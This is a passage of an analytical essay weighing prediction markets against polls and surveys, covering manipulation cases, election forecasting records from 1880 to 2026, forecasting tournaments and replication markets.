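The formula makes each bet proportional to the gap between the trader's belief and the price. If traders have equal wealth, purchases of "yes" and "no" balance when the gaps above the price add up to the same total as the gaps below it, which happens only when the price equals the average belief. In Manski's lowest case, where 60% of traders believe the chance is a little over 60% and the rest believe it is 0%, traders who bet this way would settle on a price of about 36 cents.

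So the disagreement comes down to how people size their bets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price and the average belief usually, though not always, stay close under other plausible attitudes to risk. Their version seems nearer to how people behave, since few bet their last dollar on a contract they think is a cent too cheap. But it doesn't solve the problem of the trader who has $900. When wealth is unequal, the logarithmic formula weights each trader's belief by their wealth, and in that example the price is again 50 cents.

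### Reasons to bet that are not beliefs

Attitudes to risk can also distort what a single person's bets reveal. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, had people bet with nine imaginary bookmakers on questions such as whether Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, would resign by the end of 2006. The first bookmaker's odds implied a 10% chance, the second's 20%, and so on up to 90%. Someone who thinks an event is 75% likely and cares only about average winnings bets on it with the first seven bookmakers and against it with the last two, so the point where she switches shows that her belief is between 70% and 80%.

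A cautious person behaves differently, because she would rather win a small amount often than a large amount rarely. Caution is commonly modelled by valuing a payout at its square root. If she does this and believes the event is 75% likely, she keeps betting on it until the odds imply 90%, so an observer who ignored her caution would overstate her confidence. Andersen and colleagues therefore also gave people lotteries with known chances, estimated each group's attitude to risk, and used that to correct the bets. They found the resulting beliefs "fragile", because the estimates depended on which model of risk they chose.

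People may also bet to insure themselves. On election day in 2004, leaked exit polls wrongly suggested that George W. Bush was losing. His contract fell from about 55 cents to 30, and futures on the S&P 500 share index dropped by 1%. An investor with a lot of shares could have bet against Bush as insurance while expecting him to win. Rothschild and Sethi considered whether the big Romney bettor was doing something like this, but doubted it because by 2012 share prices no longer rose and fell with the Republican's chances. When Obama's price fell from 71 cents to about 65 around his poor first debate, the index fell slightly too.

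Long shots tend to be overpriced. Horses at long odds win less often than their odds suggest, and favourites win more often, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Manski's analysis gives one possible reason. Suppose traders' estimates of an outsider's chances are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, with an average of 10%. In his model, the price has to equal the share of traders whose estimates are above it. At 10 cents that share is half, so the price rises until the two match at 16.7 cents. By the same arithmetic, a favourite whose average estimate is 90% sells for 83.3 cents. Cautious traders of the kind Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe would not produce this gap. Long shots could still be overpriced, though, because somebody who thinks a 3-cent contract is worthless has to tie up 97 cents to earn 3.

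Insiders bring a price closer to the truth but make it a worse measure of what other people think. Undark mentions bets on the removal of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, placed just before American forces seized him. Croucher reports that Kalshi suspended six candidates in 2026 for betting on their own races. A candidate may know about a private poll or a coming scandal, or he may be buying his own contract to look like a winner. Insiders also discourage others from trading, because few people want to bet against someone who already knows the answer.

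Trading volume can also mislead, because one person can buy and sell to himself to make a market look busier than it is. Sethi told Undark that this practice, called wash trading, appears to be common on Polymarket, where traders use cryptocurrency and run little risk of detection. A better check is how far a large order would now move the price, which is roughly how Hanson proposed to recognise a market whose traders have put little thought into it.

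### How long a pushed price stays pushed

The Romney bettor shows how a trader can defeat even that check. On the afternoon of election day in 2012, somebody placed orders on Intrade to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71 cents on the dollar and to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents. Other traders had to fill all of those orders before Obama's price could rise above 71 cents. His price hardly moved on Intrade that evening, while on Betfair, a larger British exchange, it moved with the news. Rothschild and Sethi traced the orders to the second-largest account in their data, which spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep Obama's price from rising. When the account stopped trading at about 9 pm, his price jumped to the Betfair level.

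The trader's intent is unproven. He may have sincerely thought Romney was underpriced. But then he should have bought on Betfair, where Romney was consistently cheaper, though Americans had trouble using it. The most plausible other motive is that he wanted to keep up donations and morale by making the race look close. If so, he probably failed, because people could see Betfair's price and openly discussed the gap between the two markets.

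Hanson expects other traders to correct a false price because they profit by doing so. One manipulated market can't test this well, because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, therefore ran a randomised experiment across 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations. In each market they bought enough "yes" to raise the price by 5 points, bought enough "no" to lower it by 5 points, or did nothing. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

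Other traders reversed part of the price change, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. After 60 days, prices were still higher in the markets where Rasooly and Rozzi had bet "yes" and lower where they had bet "no". Markets were harder to shift if they had more traders, more comments or a matching market on another site. A smaller follow-up, in markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, had similar results.

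Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. Someone who would have said 50% sees a price of 55%, supposes that somebody else knows something she doesn't, and settles on 53%, so she has much less reason to bet the price back down. A 5-point push is small enough to look like news, but a 40-point push might not fool anyone. In an older experiment, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them minutes later, and the odds showed no effect after about 20 minutes. But racing fans see many similar races and have a fair idea of what the odds should be.

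Smart and colleagues built a computer simulation to study richer manipulators. The distortion grew with the rich trader's share of the money and with how wrong he was, and it lasted longer when other traders copied the price or were slow to learn. These results follow from the rules they gave their simulated traders, but the finding about copying agrees with the field experiment. The results suggest that an obscure question with a distant answer would be the easiest to manipulate, because it has few traders and little news to correct the price.

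### How much unrepresentative traders matter

These problems make the market nearly useless for finding out what the public thinks. No weighting can turn 6,300 mostly male gamblers, with 63 of them doing most of the trading, into a representative sample of the country. A poll with a 5-point error is far better for that purpose.

Whose beliefs a price counts matters less for finding out what is true. When good news for Obama arrives, his supporters buy, the price rises, and Romney's supporters sell because the new price looks even more wrong to them than the old one. The price then reflects the news although nobody has changed sides. Repeated betting should also shift money towards the better judges. Rothschild and Sethi still call the accuracy of these markets "something of a mystery". An election happens only once, and in 2012 the trader who posted many of the prices lost $6.9 million.

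A direct test would be to run two markets on the same short-term questions, one open to anyone with any amount of money and the other limited to people whom researchers picked at random from the public and gave equal budgets. If the open market had the better Brier score, the gain from attracting informed people would outweigh any loss from attracting unrepresentative ones.

A cheaper test would use questions that exchanges already list. Researchers would ask a representative sample for probabilities on them, then sort the questions by how far young men's answers differ from everyone else's. If prices err towards young men's views on the questions where that gap is widest, the make-up of the traders is making prices less accurate.

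Either test needs many questions. For events priced near 50 cents, researchers need about 800 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias, and about 4,900 for a 2-point bias. The dozens of races on an election night aren't independent because, as Gelman told Croucher, polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere, and traders on those races read the polls.

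## Which has forecast elections better

Elections provide the longest record for comparing polls with betting prices. They have clear terms and fixed dates, and Americans were betting on presidents half a century before scientific polling began. Polls give vote shares and prices give chances of winning, so one has to be converted into the other before they can be compared.

### Turning a lead into a chance

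Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) describes a hypothetical poll in which 51 people say they will vote for A and 49 for B. If those hundred people are the whole electorate and are all certain to vote as they said, A's contract should sell for almost $1, although the race is close.

A candidate's chance of winning depends on her lead in the polls and on how far polls usually miss. Suppose she leads by 3 points, and past polls have typically missed the final margin by 4 points, about as much as the national polls did in 2020. She loses only if the polls have overstated her lead by more than 3 points. If polling errors follow a bell curve, she has a 77% chance of winning. In general, the chance is Φ(L/s), where L is the lead, s is the standard deviation of the error in the lead, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

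| Lead in the polls | Typical error of 4 points | Typical error of 6 points | Typical error of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| 3 points | 77% | 69% | 65% |
| 5 points | 89% | 80% | 73% |
| 8 points | 98% | 91% | 84% |

Error here means the error in the lead. In a two-way race, a poll that overstates one candidate's share by 2 points gets the lead wrong by 4, because it understates the other's share by the same amount. Chance alone gives the lead in a poll of 1,000 people a typical error of about 3 points. Nonresponse and late changes of mind add to that.

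The same formula can be used to estimate the polling error that traders are assuming. In the Maine Senate race, the Democrat's 3-point lead matches her price of 68 cents if the typical error is about 6.4 points, which is reasonable for a single poll of one state.

### The Iowa markets

In 1988 the University of Iowa opened a small exchange, the Iowa Electronic Markets, where nobody could invest more than $500. Its first contracts avoided the conversion problem because each paid one cent for every percentage point of the vote a candidate won. A contract's price was therefore a forecast of the candidate's vote share, in the same units as a poll.

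*Prediction market accuracy in the long run*, by Berg, Nelson and Rietz, compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 national polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The price was closer to the final result than the poll 74% of the time. In all five elections, the market significantly outperformed the polls more than 100 days before the vote. Supporters of prediction markets, including Wolfers and Zitzewitz, have often cited the Iowa record.

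Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, found that the Iowa market price was closer to the election result than the latest poll on 75% of days, with an average error of 2.4 points against 4.5. They objected to this comparison because a poll taken in May measures what voters want in May. Early leads usually shrink, and polls tend to understate support for the party in power during the summer, so anyone who knows these patterns can correct for them.

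To do so, Erikson and Wlezien collected virtually every national poll since 1952. For each day from 200 days before an election to the day before it, they fitted the equation

final share − 50 = a + b × (poll share − 50),

where both shares belong to the party in power. The number b started below 0.4 at 200 days and rose to about 0.8 by the end. If a president leads by 60% to 40% half a year before the election, the 10 points above an even split shrink to about 4, for a forecast of about 54% plus whatever small correction a adds. For each election they used only polls from earlier ones, so their forecasts had no benefit of hindsight.

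After this correction, the polls missed the final vote share by 2.1 points on average, slightly less than the market's 2.4, and were closer on 55% of days. A weekly average of the corrected polls missed by 1.7 points and was closer on 63% of days. The market's worst year was 1992, when traders kept expecting George H. W. Bush to recover, but he lost to Bill Clinton. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that savvy traders may have relied on a well-regarded economic model that gave Bush 56% of the vote.

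The gap was wider in the contracts that paid $1 if a candidate won the popular vote, which Iowa had offered since 1992. Erikson and Wlezien turned each day's corrected poll into a chance of winning, using the method above and the typical error for that point in the campaign. This estimate was closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days. The table shows the average chance that each source gave the eventual popular-vote winner.

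| Election | Winner of the popular vote | Iowa price | Corrected polls | Days on which the polls were closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Clinton | 62% | 78% | 85% |
| 1996 | Clinton | 71% | 92% | 99% |
| 2000 | Gore | 50% | 57% | 70% |
| 2004 | Bush | 55% | 69% | 91% |

More than 90 days before an election, traders kept the price near 50 cents no matter how lopsided the polls were. They seemed to expect more surprises than campaigns usually have. Someone who bought one contract a day on whichever candidate was underpriced according to the corrected polls would have made a 15% profit.

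The 87% figure covers 656 days but only four elections. One result determines which forecast looks better on every day of a campaign, because the better forecast is the one that gave the winner the higher probability that day. A fairer comparison uses the probability each source gave to all four results together. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 12% for the market and 28% for the polls. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the polls by about 2.3 to 1, which is useful evidence but much weaker than "87% of days" suggests.

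Correcting for usual biases can also improve market forecasts. The economist David Rothschild (2009) compared polls and market prices in the 2008 elections after correcting the polls for their usual drift and the prices for their usual bias, including the tendency to overprice long shots. The corrected prices gave more accurate probabilities than the corrected polls early in the campaign and in races whose result was uncertain. However, nearly all of his races were held on the same day, and 2008 was a strong Democratic year almost everywhere.

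Erikson and Wlezien also asked whether traders knew anything the polls had missed. A gambler who bet that the vote share would be above the latest corrected poll's prediction when the Iowa price was above it, and below when the price was below, would have won 58% of the time. With a week's average of polls in place of the latest poll, the gambler would have won only 52% of the time. Most of what the traders added came from ignoring single unusual polls.

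### Betting before there were polls

The Iowa data start in 1988, but brokers had been taking bets on presidential elections in street markets around Wall Street since at least 1880. In *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, Erikson and Wlezien (2012) used those prices, later odds from London bookmakers and modern online prices to compare markets with polls in 30 elections up to 2008. They had prices only from the last days of each campaign.

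Before scientific polls arrived in 1936, the betting favourite won every election except the one in 1916. From 1936 to 2008, bettors picked the wrong winner of the popular vote in three of 16 elections (1948, 1976 and 2000). In 1948 a contract on Thomas Dewey cost 89 cents and the polls also predicted that he would win, but Harry Truman beat him.

To compare prices with polls in the same units, Erikson and Wlezien fitted one line predicting the final vote from prices and another predicting it from polls, then measured how far the results typically fell from each line.

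| Period | Source | Elections | Typical miss in the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1932 | Betting prices | 14 | 2.3 points |
| 1936–2008 | Betting prices | 16 | 4.4 points |
| 1936–2008 | Polls | 19 | 2.7 points |
| 1952–2008 | Betting prices | 12 | 2.3 points |
| 1952–2008 | Polls | 15 | 1.4 points |

Betting prices became less accurate when polls arrived and more accurate when the polls improved, as one would expect if bettors mostly followed the polls. From 1936 on, prices tracked the polls more closely than they tracked the votes. Erikson and Wlezien found that prices added nothing to the polls when they included both in one equation. They admit this is a hard test for a market, because by election eve the polls contain nearly everything there is to know.

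The early period is the best evidence in this record for Hanson's view of markets. Bettors gauged the vote about as well as modern pollsters do, even though no scientific surveys existed. Erikson and Wlezien think it helped that people bet large sums and that many bet on the candidate they favored, which let more dispassionate bettors win money from them.

### The 2024 presidential election

In the autumn of 2024, prediction market prices gave Donald Trump a better chance of winning than the best-known forecasting models did. These models average polls, adjust them much as Erikson and Wlezien did, and simulate the election many times to get a probability. Nate Silver's model finished the campaign at 50–50. Trump won, and many people concluded that markets had beaten polls.

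Some of the money behind Trump's price came from Théo, the French trader who had commissioned polls about people's neighbours. He bet that Trump would win the popular vote as well as the presidency, which many observers thought unlikely. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that he stood to make almost $50 million. Before Théo was identified, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that the high Trump prices were probably the result of manipulation. Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's motive was known.

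Crane and Strumpf (2026) provide the most detailed scores in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. They compared Kalshi, which supplied its trading data, with other exchanges and the models over the final month. The table gives average daily Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Contests | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
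| Presidency, nationwide | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Seven battleground states | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | none |

The markets' clear lead in the first row rests on a single event. Kalshi's price for Trump averaged about 57 cents, and the models averaged 50% or 51%. Had Harris won, Kalshi would have scored worse, at about 0.33, while the models would still have scored about 0.25. Trump's victory was 1.14 times as likely at 57% as at 50%, so someone who had trusted both equally should now be about 53% sure that the market's probability was the better one. Polymarket's Trump price averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's, perhaps partly because of Théo, so it scored better still. If Trump had lost, people would now be citing Théo's trades as proof that one rich trader can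 distort a market.

Trump won all seven battleground states, so they add less evidence than seven independent results would. A forecaster who leaned slightly towards him everywhere was bound to do better in each one.

Traders may simply have expected the polls to understate Trump again. If so, that habit can improve their forecasts when the polls lean towards the Democrats, but worsen them when they don't. Arpitrage's *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* compared the exchange PredictIt with FiveThirtyEight in eight key Senate races in 2022, when the polls did not lean towards the Democrats as they had in earlier elections, and found that PredictIt did worse.

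Critics instead attributed Trump's high price to the traders being young men who liked him. Kalshi's data give this little support. About 86% of its election traders were men and half were under 30, but people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Those who made more than 5,000 trades put 64% of theirs on Trump, and they supplied 79% of all the money. Among traders with more than 100 trades, Crane and Strumpf found no link between the side they took and how their neighbourhood had voted. However, a neighbourhood's vote is a poor guide to one person's politics, since a young trader in a Democratic city may well have voted for Trump.

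### Races that few people bet on

Markets did worse further down the ballot. Sethi, Seager and colleagues, in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared Polymarket with the models of FiveThirtyEight, The Economist and Silver from August to election day 2024. The comparison covered the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races.

They distrusted the average daily Brier score because it can reward a forecast that drifts predictably towards the result. Silver's model drifted in this way that August. It assumed that the Democratic convention would briefly lift Harris's polls, so it discounted them for a few weeks. No lift came, and her forecast chances fell for two weeks before returning to roughly where they had been. Someone who knew about the assumption could have predicted the return, and a good forecast would already have allowed for it.

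Sethi and colleagues simulated a trader who believes a model and bets against the market whenever the two disagree. The trader would not have made money with any of the three models on the main contract, the presidency, but would have made clear profits with some of them in less visible races. Sethi and colleagues attribute this partly to the small amount of money in those markets.

Crane and Strumpf found the same split with a simpler test, in which the trader buys one contract a day on the side the model favours. Someone who followed FiveThirtyEight would have lost 92 cents of each dollar staked on the national race and gained 58 cents per dollar on the House districts. The 24 districts drew $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each, while the two main national contracts drew $168 million. Kalshi opened the district contracts only six days before the vote, so Crane and Strumpf can't tell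 whether the district prices were worse because of the lack of money or because of a bad week. A market on a scientific dispute would probably be closer in size to a House district market than to the presidential one.

How well "the models" score depends heavily on which model one picks. Andrew Gelman, who helped build The Economist's model, wrote in a 2025 blog post about the study that the model would probably have done better with a colleague's ideas for the presidential forecast. Raw polls are easier for markets to beat than models are. In *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025) found Polymarket superior to the polls in 2024, above all in swing states, but they compared its prices with uncorrected voting intentions. Erikson and Wlezien had objected to that comparison in 2008.

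Accuracy also varies between prediction markets. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. By their measure, 93% of PredictIt's markets did better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Prices for the same event differed between exchanges, and opportunities to profit by buying on one and selling on another peaked in the final two weeks, when prices should have been closest.

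Clinton and Huang's ranking is almost the reverse of Crane and Strumpf's. In the latter, PredictIt, which limited traders to $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the national race and trailed every other exchange. The two rankings can both be right because they measure different things. Crane and Strumpf scored probabilities on a single race, where PredictIt was the least confident in Trump. Clinton and Huang counted markets, and the exchanges listed different ones. An exchange with many odd questions will have more failures than one that sticks to the main races.

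### The misses and the midterms of 2026

Prediction markets had several embarrassing results before the 2026 midterms. Kalshi traders gave Angie Nixon less than a 10% chance in Florida's Democratic primary for the Senate, and David Crowley less than a 10% chance in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but both won. On the morning of Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October, Kalshi and Polymarket both put Flávio Bolsonaro's chance of winning at roughly 80%, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat him by nearly 4.4 million votes. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that also cites an upset in Serbia and a market on Israel's next prime minister, where traders still disagreed about the answer three days after the vote.

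Christopher Wlezien told Croucher that Brazil gave him pause. When colleagues pointed out that Kalshi gave the Democrat in Ohio's race for governor a chance near 80%, though she led the polls by only a few points, he answered, "That's where Bolsonaro was." By the conversion above, a lead of 3 to 5 points with a typical error of 4 to 6 points implies a 69% to 89% chance of winning, so the market price was consistent with the polls. Petrila (2026), in *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers*, reported that polls and markets both got Ohio right.

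Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The table shows the final chances that forecasters gave them, as listed in Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so he was evaluating his own model.

| Forecast | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
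| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

The markets did worse than the best models but better than the others. Morris also reports that his forecast of who would control Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from the start of August. His model gave the Democrats a better chance than Kalshi did on practically every day, so their win decided nearly all of those comparisons at once. On the final figures, the combined result in the two chambers was about 1.09 times as likely under his model as under Kalshi's prices.

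The polls did worse than the market prices on the election result. National polls understated the Democrats' lead by about 5 points, but they still had the right party ahead. Had they missed by as much in the other direction, the Democrats might have lost the Senate, and the markets would have been wrong too.

The New York Times scored forecasts of individual races and concluded that for most of the campaign the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators, but did better as election day approached and the polls "became stale" (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). Morris (2026) confirms in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the markets were more accurate than his model on individual races in the final days. Williams (2026) reported in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets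 had largely outperformed late polls at naming the winners of several key races.

A late advantage for markets makes sense because a pollster needs days to interview people and publish the results, whereas a trader can act at once on early-voting figures or a last-minute scandal. It also fits Hanson's claim that prices absorb fresh news, but it is little evidence either way on his larger hope that markets would forecast further ahead. Erikson and Wlezien found that the Iowa prices did worst relative to corrected polls early in the campaign. Rothschild's 2008 data showed the opposite, so it is unclear which source is better months in advance.

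### How many races a fair test needs

Favourites priced at 80 cents should lose one time in five. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Kalshi's 80-cent favourites really win only 60% of the time. A loss like Bolsonaro's is twice as likely if that is true (40%) as it is if the prices are right (20%), so her odds should double from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

The primaries are harder to judge because nobody has said how many other outsiders were priced at a few cents and lost. If an exchange lists 100 primaries in a year and each has an outsider at 8 cents, about eight of those outsiders should win if the prices are accurate. Newspapers report those upsets and ignore the roughly 92 races that the favourites win. The right check is to collect every contract that traded near 80 cents at a fixed time before the vote and count the winners. If such favourites really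 win only 70% of the time, a researcher needs about 140 independent races for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they win 75% of the time, she needs about 530.

Showing that a market forecasts better than a model takes even more races, unless the two disagree sharply. The next table shows how many independent races are needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap between their Brier scores, assuming that the model's forecast is always 50% and the market's probability is exactly right.

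| Market's probability | Model's probability | Independent races needed |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 50% | about 1,600 |
| 60% | 50% | about 750 |
| 70% | 50% | about 165 |

The first row is roughly the disagreement over Trump in 2024. The United States has held 37 presidential elections since 1880.

Senate races provide more data, but races decided on the same night are not independent. If the errors in 35 Senate races have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the races carry as much information as 35 / (1 + 34 × 0.2), or about 4.5 independent ones. Even if the market and the model disagreed by 20 points in every race, a researcher would need about 37 such nights, or more than 70 years of Senate elections, to tell which forecasts better.

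Including elections in other countries would provide more independent results sooner, since a polling error in Brazil probably has little to do with one in Ohio. A fair comparison would take all the races that exchanges list around the world, record the price and the model's forecast on the same day, say 30 days before the vote, and score each race once. It would also have to choose the models in advance. In 2026, someone who chose a model after the votes were in could have made models look better than markets by picking the best one, or worse by picking The Economist's Senate forecast.

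## Markets and surveys compared on the same questions

Election polls and election markets differ in who takes part, when they answer and which question they answer, so when one does better, it is hard to tell why. Some researchers have removed most of these differences by asking the same questions in a market and a survey at the same time. They have done this with questions about world events, repeats of scientific experiments and economic statistics.

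### Traders who also stated a probability

In their study of IARPA's forecasting tournament, Dana and colleagues asked traders for a probability with every order. The market and the survey therefore used the same people at the same moment, when they could see the same recent prices and offers. The Good Judgment Project had assigned these volunteers to the market at random. They placed 46,168 orders, of which about 37,000 were matched with another trader's order.

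After weighting and adjustment, the stated probabilities scored 0.210 and the market price 0.227, on a scale where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The difference is small, equivalent to always giving the right answer a 67.6% chance instead of 66.3%. Dana and colleagues report a 12% improvement, but the improvement calculated from their scores is about 7%, and it could be due to chance.

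The market price easily beat a plain average of the same probabilities. Only the method of combining the answers differed, so this result supports the claim that markets are good at giving weight to the right people. But traders' influence on the price also depended on how much they traded, whereas the survey weights came from each person's past accuracy. The ten most active of the 535 volunteers placed 44% of the shares ordered.

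Dana and colleagues also averaged the price with the combined probabilities. This mixture scored 0.210 as well, but its advantage over the price was statistically significant because it varied much less from question to question. It beat the price on 85% of the 113 questions. So the traders' stated probabilities contained information that the price did not reflect. Hanson would expect traders to exploit such information, but they could see only prices and offers, not the average of everyone's stated probabilities.

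One reason for the gap is that people don't always trade on their beliefs. In 16% of orders, the trader would lose money on average if her own stated probability was right, for example by bidding 65 for a contract she thought had a 45% chance of paying 100. This happened in 13% of orders that opened a new position and 28% of orders that reversed an old one. Dana and colleagues suggest that some of these people were accepting a poor price to lock in a profit. Someone who saw only such a trade would wrongly conclude that the trader had changed her mind about the event.

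The survey did best early on. The table gives the scores for the first and second halves of the time each question was open.

| Period | Market price | Combined survey answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.271 | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| Second half | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.181 |

The survey also did better when there was a wide gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the lowest price anyone would accept. Dana and colleagues wondered whether this was because many offers were never accepted, so the price did not reflect what the people making them knew. But the survey did no better when they added the probabilities people had stated with those offers.

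None of this shows what money does, because the volunteers' pay did not depend on their results.

### Ordinary crowds and elite ones

In the larger experiment described in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to trade in a market, answer a survey alone, or answer a survey in teams, and compared the results on 261 events. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the surveys' errors were 10% to 20% smaller than the market's.

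Atanasov says part of the advantage came from how the researchers weighted the survey answers. About twenty questions were enough to show who was skilled, and people who updated their forecasts often and in small steps also tended to be more accurate. Such people gain more influence in a market only after they have made money. He also found that people who rated themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves modestly. This weakens the argument that markets work well because informed traders bet more, since traders have to judge their own expertise before deciding how much to stake.

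Bayesian Investor, a trader who took part in the tournament for four years, thinks the comparison was somewhat unfair to markets (*Superforecasting*, 2017). He points out that everyone started each year with the same amount of play money, which left little time for good traders to grow rich and bad ones to go broke. Traders were also less active than team members, perhaps because they had no teammates to encourage them. In two of the four years he did well by exploiting weaknesses in the project's automated dealers, without much understanding of the questions, which got him into the elite group.

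The design of a market can affect its accuracy. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 1,340 people to two kinds of market. In one, people traded with each other, as in the earlier study. In the other, they traded with an automated dealer that used Hanson's logarithmic rule. Across 147 questions, the market with the dealer scored 0.211 and the other 0.245 (lower is better), a 14% improvement. The difference was largest on questions with few traders, where Hanson had expected his rule to help most.

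In the following season the project used only the market with the dealer and compared it with team surveys on 136 questions. It ran both methods with an ordinary crowd of more than 400 people and with a much smaller elite crowd, whose members had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The table gives the scores.

| Method | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market with an automated dealer | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
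| Team survey, weighted and adjusted | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The elite crowds were about 21% more accurate, and the gap between markets and surveys was small enough to be due to chance. A plain average of the elite teams' answers scored 0.166, better than the ordinary teams' answers after weighting and adjustment. With only two elite teams, 24 to 28 people in total, the plain average still scored about 0.176.

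The elite forecasters were not randomly assigned to markets or surveys, because most stayed with the method they already knew, so the second column is weaker evidence about the two methods than the first. The elite market's prices were also too close to 50%, whereas in an ideal market traders would already have bought the underpriced favourites. When Atanasov and colleagues moved the prices further from 50%, using a setting that had worked the season before, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, nearly as good as the survey's 0.156.

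These results also bear on Caplan's claim that a winning record shows good judgment. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between rank in one season and rank in the next was 0.38 in the surveys but only 0.20 in the markets, where a single large bet could decide someone's rank for the season. Still, the very best traders were good forecasters. When the project moved them into survey teams, they did as well as people who had earned elite status in surveys.

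Some popular summaries of the tournament report a different result. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Philip Tetlock as saying that prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, while teams of superforecasters beat markets by 15% to 30%. He may have been describing the teams' answers before the weighting and adjustment that put ordinary teams ahead of the market. A claim from this tournament that markets beat surveys, or the reverse, is incomplete without an account of how the survey answers were combined.

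### Will the experiment work a second time?

No judge can simply declare whether a published psychology finding is true, so researchers have bet on a proxy question that can be settled. They bet on whether a planned repeat of the experiment, with new participants, will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

Traders in replication markets are mostly academics. Before trading, they answer a survey asking for the probability that each study will replicate. The organisers give them tokens to trade contracts that each pay one token if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. An automated dealer sets the prices using Hanson's rule. The market closes after 10 days to two weeks, and traders later exchange their tokens for money. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects and counted only survey answers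 from people who also traded, so the same people again used both methods.

Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first project, published in 2015, on psychology experiments. Colin Camerer and colleagues published projects on experimental economics in 2016 and on social science papers from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. Eskil Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran markets on Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The table counts a method as right if it gave at least a 50% chance of replicating to a study that replicated, or less than 50% to one that didn't.

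| Project | Studies | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber 2015, psychology | 40 | 15 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) |
| Camerer 2016, economics | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| Camerer 2018, social science | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) |
| Forsell 2019, Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) |
| All four | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

The market was right about seven more of the 103 studies than the survey was, a difference that Gordon and colleagues found could easily be chance. The market and the survey covered the same studies, but the researchers' test treats them as if they had covered different ones. The published counts imply that the two methods agreed on 92 studies and that the market was right on nine of the 11 where they differed. Two equally good methods would split 11 disagreements at least that unevenly about 7% of the time, so this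 is only weak evidence that the market was better.

Gordon and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the market when they measured the average gap between each forecast and the outcome. The gap was 0.384 for the market and 0.423 for the survey, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But this measure rewards exaggeration, as Healy's straight-line payment does, so it favoured the market, whose prices were further from 50% than the survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues rounded each survey answer to yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the survey's gap fell to 0.39, almost the same as the market's. Brier scores would give a fairer comparison.

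Both methods were too optimistic. The average price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% of the studies replicated. The forecasts were much more reliable when they were pessimistic. Only three of the 31 studies that the market predicted would fail replicated, whereas 25 of the 72 that it predicted would replicate did not.

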